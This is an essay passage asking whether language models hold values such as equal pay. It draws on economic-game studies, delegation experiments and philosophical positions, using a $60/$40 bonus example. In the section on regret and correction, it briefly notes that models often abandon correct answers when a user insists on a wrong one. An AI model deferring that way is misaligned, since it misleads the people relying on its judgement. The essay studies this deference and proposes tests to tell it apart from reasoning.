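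Shanahan and colleagues confine their argument to pre-trained models. They say that further training may blur the distinction between simulator and character, and today's assistants have all had a great deal of further training. *ANIMASK* (2026) offers some evidence that the underlying model affects how the character behaves. The study turned 40 books and scripts into simulated worlds and had six models, from different providers, play the characters from a certain point in the story. Although the characters had rich personalities and conflicting goals, the stories tended to converge. Most often they ended in a standstill, with the characters keeping their goals, avoiding irreversible moves and waiting.

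If this is right, a model playing a ruthless finance director and the same model playing a union representative might share a leaning that neither description contains. The simulation may have contributed to the result, since its rules ended a story once the plot stopped moving. All six models tended the same way, so the study is better evidence of a caution common to current models than of any one model's values. It is still evidence that the description in the prompt doesn't fully explain what a character does. But the description does matter, since the word "selfish" more than halved Llama's giving in the dictator game.

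The person who delegates the decision is also a candidate. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate every whole-pound split of £10 in a dictator game. Half read that a person chose the split, and half read that the person had delegated the choice to a language model. Participants could earn extra money by matching the most common rating, so their answers reflect what they thought the shared norm was as well as their own opinions.

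Both groups rated the equal split most appropriate. But eight of the 11 splits received lower ratings when a model made them, including every split that favoured the dictator. On a scale from −1 to 1, the largest drop was 0.21, for giving £4. This is less than a third of the distance between neighbouring answers, such as "somewhat appropriate" and "very appropriate". The rating for the equal split dropped by 0.20, so participants cannot have objected only to unfairness. Some may have disliked leaving such a decision to a machine at all.

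A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used the ultimatum game, in which the recipient can reject an offer and leave both sides with nothing. Participants thought it more acceptable to reject an offer of six or more out of ten if a model had made it on someone's behalf than if a person had made it. Their judgments did not differ reliably for low offers. They also found it about equally acceptable for a person and for a model acting on a person's behalf to reject an offer.

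Niszczota and Antoniou infer that people expect a model acting for someone to be neither mean to the other side nor too generous with its user's money. This expectation makes a delegated split hard to interpret, because a model that keeps £8 of £10 for its user might not care about equal shares, or it might put loyalty to the user first. Delegation also brings self-interest back into the decision, since the user gains from a selfish split even though the model doesn't.

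People also act on behalf of others, and we do not conclude from this that they have no values. A lawyer may bargain hard for one client and offer generous terms for another. We would learn what the lawyer cares about from what stays the same across clients and from which instructions the lawyer refuses. Researchers could test a model in the same way by changing its persona, its user and its instructions while leaving the two employees as they were. The best explanation for the $60/$40 split would be the role if the split appeared only when the model was playing a finance director, and the model itself if the split persisted through every change.

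### Regret and correction in a model

Regret, efforts to do better, and responses to criticism and reasons were among the signs that helped in the cases of Juliet, Huck and the unwilling addict. A model can produce most of these. If someone tells it that it has paid two equal contributors unequally, it will probably apologise, explain why equal pay matters and propose $50 each. But it might do this without valuing fairness, because an apology is also the most likely continuation of a conversation in which someone complains, and human raters may have rewarded apologies in training.

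The manager can check whether the apology has anything to do with fairness by also making a bad complaint. Suppose the model divides the money equally, and the manager objects that this is unfair to the employee whose name comes first. If the model apologises again and changes the split, it is deferring to the manager. This could well happen, since models often give up correct answers when a user insists on a wrong one. If the model defends the equal split and corrects only the unequal one, it is responding to reasons, at least in this case.

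Statements about feelings present a similar problem. In the punishment study, Liu and colleagues also compared rounds with and without a required emotion report. Reporting emotions made punishment more likely, and the effect was larger in three of the four models than in people. The researchers conclude that the models use something like emotion in their decisions. But the reports were in the context window when the models decided, so the text itself may have primed the decisions. The researchers checked for this in people by having a separate group solve an arithmetic problem instead of reporting feelings, and that group punished less. They describe no such check for the models. The experiment shows that a model's words about its feelings can affect its later decisions, but not that the model had a feeling before it wrote them.

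Human regret is partly learned too. Parents teach children to say sorry long before the children mean it, and we don't dismiss adults' apologies for that reason. We judge them by what people do afterwards. A manager who regrets one month's bonuses, for example, can pay the next month's differently. This test is harder to apply to a model without a memory feature, because it starts the next session with no record of the correction. We couldn't use its failure to improve to judge whether the apology was sincere, since the failure would show that it cannot remember.

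Some signs that a model values fairness depend less on what it says about itself. One is whether it notices unfairness when nobody has asked about it. For example, researchers could have an agent preparing the payroll come across an old payment of $60 and $40 to equal contributors, and record whether it raises the matter. Another sign is whether its splits change when the contributions change but not when the names do. Training can produce this behaviour as well. But a model that noticed and corrected unequal pay across many unfamiliar situations would be doing most of what we expect of someone who values equal pay, wherever the habit came from.

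### Four accounts of what a model values

These differences are relevant to four positions about what, if anything, a model values. The table applies each position to a model that always endorses equal pay but regularly splits the bonus $60 and $40.

| Position | What it implies about this model |
|---|---|
| Allocations are the values | It does not value equal pay |
| Endorsements are the values | It values equal pay and fails to act on it |
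| Values are the pattern across both | It values equal pay in part, and a good description says when it acts on it |
| Models have no values, only responses to context | It neither values equal pay nor fails to |

The view that a model's values are the allocations it makes resembles some views about people, such as Sechrest's claim that we infer attitudes only from behaviour. It is appealing for practical reasons, because employees receive what the model allocates, not what it says about fairness. But it is harder to defend for models than for people. Its defenders have to explain why a number in a reply counts as behaviour while a sentence about equal pay does not. They also have to decide which allocations represent the model's values, since allocations change with the system prompt.

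Watson's account of people comes close to equating their values with what they endorse, and a model can give the calm, considered answers on which that account relies. But models' descriptions of their own behaviour predict it poorly, and developers can directly train models to give considered answers. Watson also requires values to have some influence on conduct, so a model whose endorsement of fairness never affected how it divided resources would fail that requirement.

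Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, come nearest to the third position. They define a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" that its judgements reflect across many contexts. They put questions based on 625 scenarios to 106 models, 150,000 times each, and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. Each model's answers varied between queries but clustered around a centre. The centres for the advanced models were close together, at or beyond the edge of the human range.

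This is evidence of a stable pattern, though some of it is weaker than it looks. In 11 of 21 representative models, the answers varied less than those of any national group. But this compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people, and one person who took a survey thousands of times would probably also vary less than a nation. Zhang and colleagues also support the idea of a fixed core with a test in which models kept choosing the same wrong emoji for a tweet, but a stable mistake about emojis is not a value. Above all, the pattern consists of answers to survey-style questions. To show that a model values equal pay in the sense of the third position, researchers would also have to include how it divides money.

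Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. They accept that people can still learn true things from the outputs. If they are right, a model that writes that equal contributors deserve equal pay has not literally said so, and splitting money unequally between such contributors would not contradict anything it said. This does not rule out models having values, since a dog has preferences without meaning anything by words. The argument would also apply to a split that the model only writes down, but less clearly to a payment it makes as an agent, because the money arrives whether or not the instruction had literal meaning.

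Others locate the values in the people who wrote the training text. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that a model's predictions implicitly depend on the values that guided those authors, which is why it is unlikely to complete "Killing innocent people is" with a word of approval. This explains where a model's moral leanings come from. It does not show that they are not the model's own, because people also take most of their values from others, and we still call them theirs. (The citizens of *Brave New World* show that such inheritance can be troubling, but that problem is as hard for people as for models.)

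Perhaps the simplest argument for the fourth position is that a model's preferences change too much with the context to count as preferences. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models favoured in short and long answers. The correlation was very weak in pre-trained models without further alignment training. This result fits Shanahan and colleagues' picture of a simulator without a voice of its own, but it is limited to models of that kind.

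However, responding to context does not rule out having values. A person who values equal pay for equal work will still pay unequal contributors differently. The fourth position is right about a model if the model's responses follow no pattern related to fairness, or if the only pattern comes from irrelevant details such as the order of the names. This has to be tested for each model.

The third position fits the evidence best. It avoids an arbitrary choice between two kinds of text, and it can count a model's explanations and corrections as evidence alongside its allocations. It also keeps part of the third premise, because a model's words and allocations can belong to one pattern of dispositions, as a person's do. But the reason for giving people's allocations more weight than their words does not apply to models, since it rests largely on what people give up, the temptations they face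 and their continuing memory.

### Predicting the next allocation

A manager can use a model's past allocations without accepting any of the four positions. The manager need only accept the more modest claim that these allocations are the best guide to what the model will allocate in similar cases. This claim is about prediction, so it would hold even for a machine without values, such as a vending machine.

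For an identical request, the claim follows almost entirely from statistics. Suppose the manager runs the bonus request 100 times in fresh sessions, and 90 of the runs produce a split of $60 and $40. If the model and the settings stay the same, the long-run rate of unequal splits is probably between about 83 and 94 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Nobody could make such a precise forecast from the model's statements about equal pay without first checking how well its statements matched its splits.

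Predictions from past choices become less certain as the new situation differs more from the old ones. The records that Blandfort and Pawar used helped only modestly to predict what models did in new situations, and people's donations to charity were almost no help in predicting their interest in volunteering. Seeing a model divide a $100 bonus a hundred times may therefore be a poor guide to how it would share out redundancies or places on a course.

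Asking the model directly about the same case might sometimes predict what it will do as well as the record does, but nobody has compared the two for bonuses. The record also covers only one version of a model under one system prompt. When the developer replaces the model or the company rewrites the prompt, the manager has to run the requests again.
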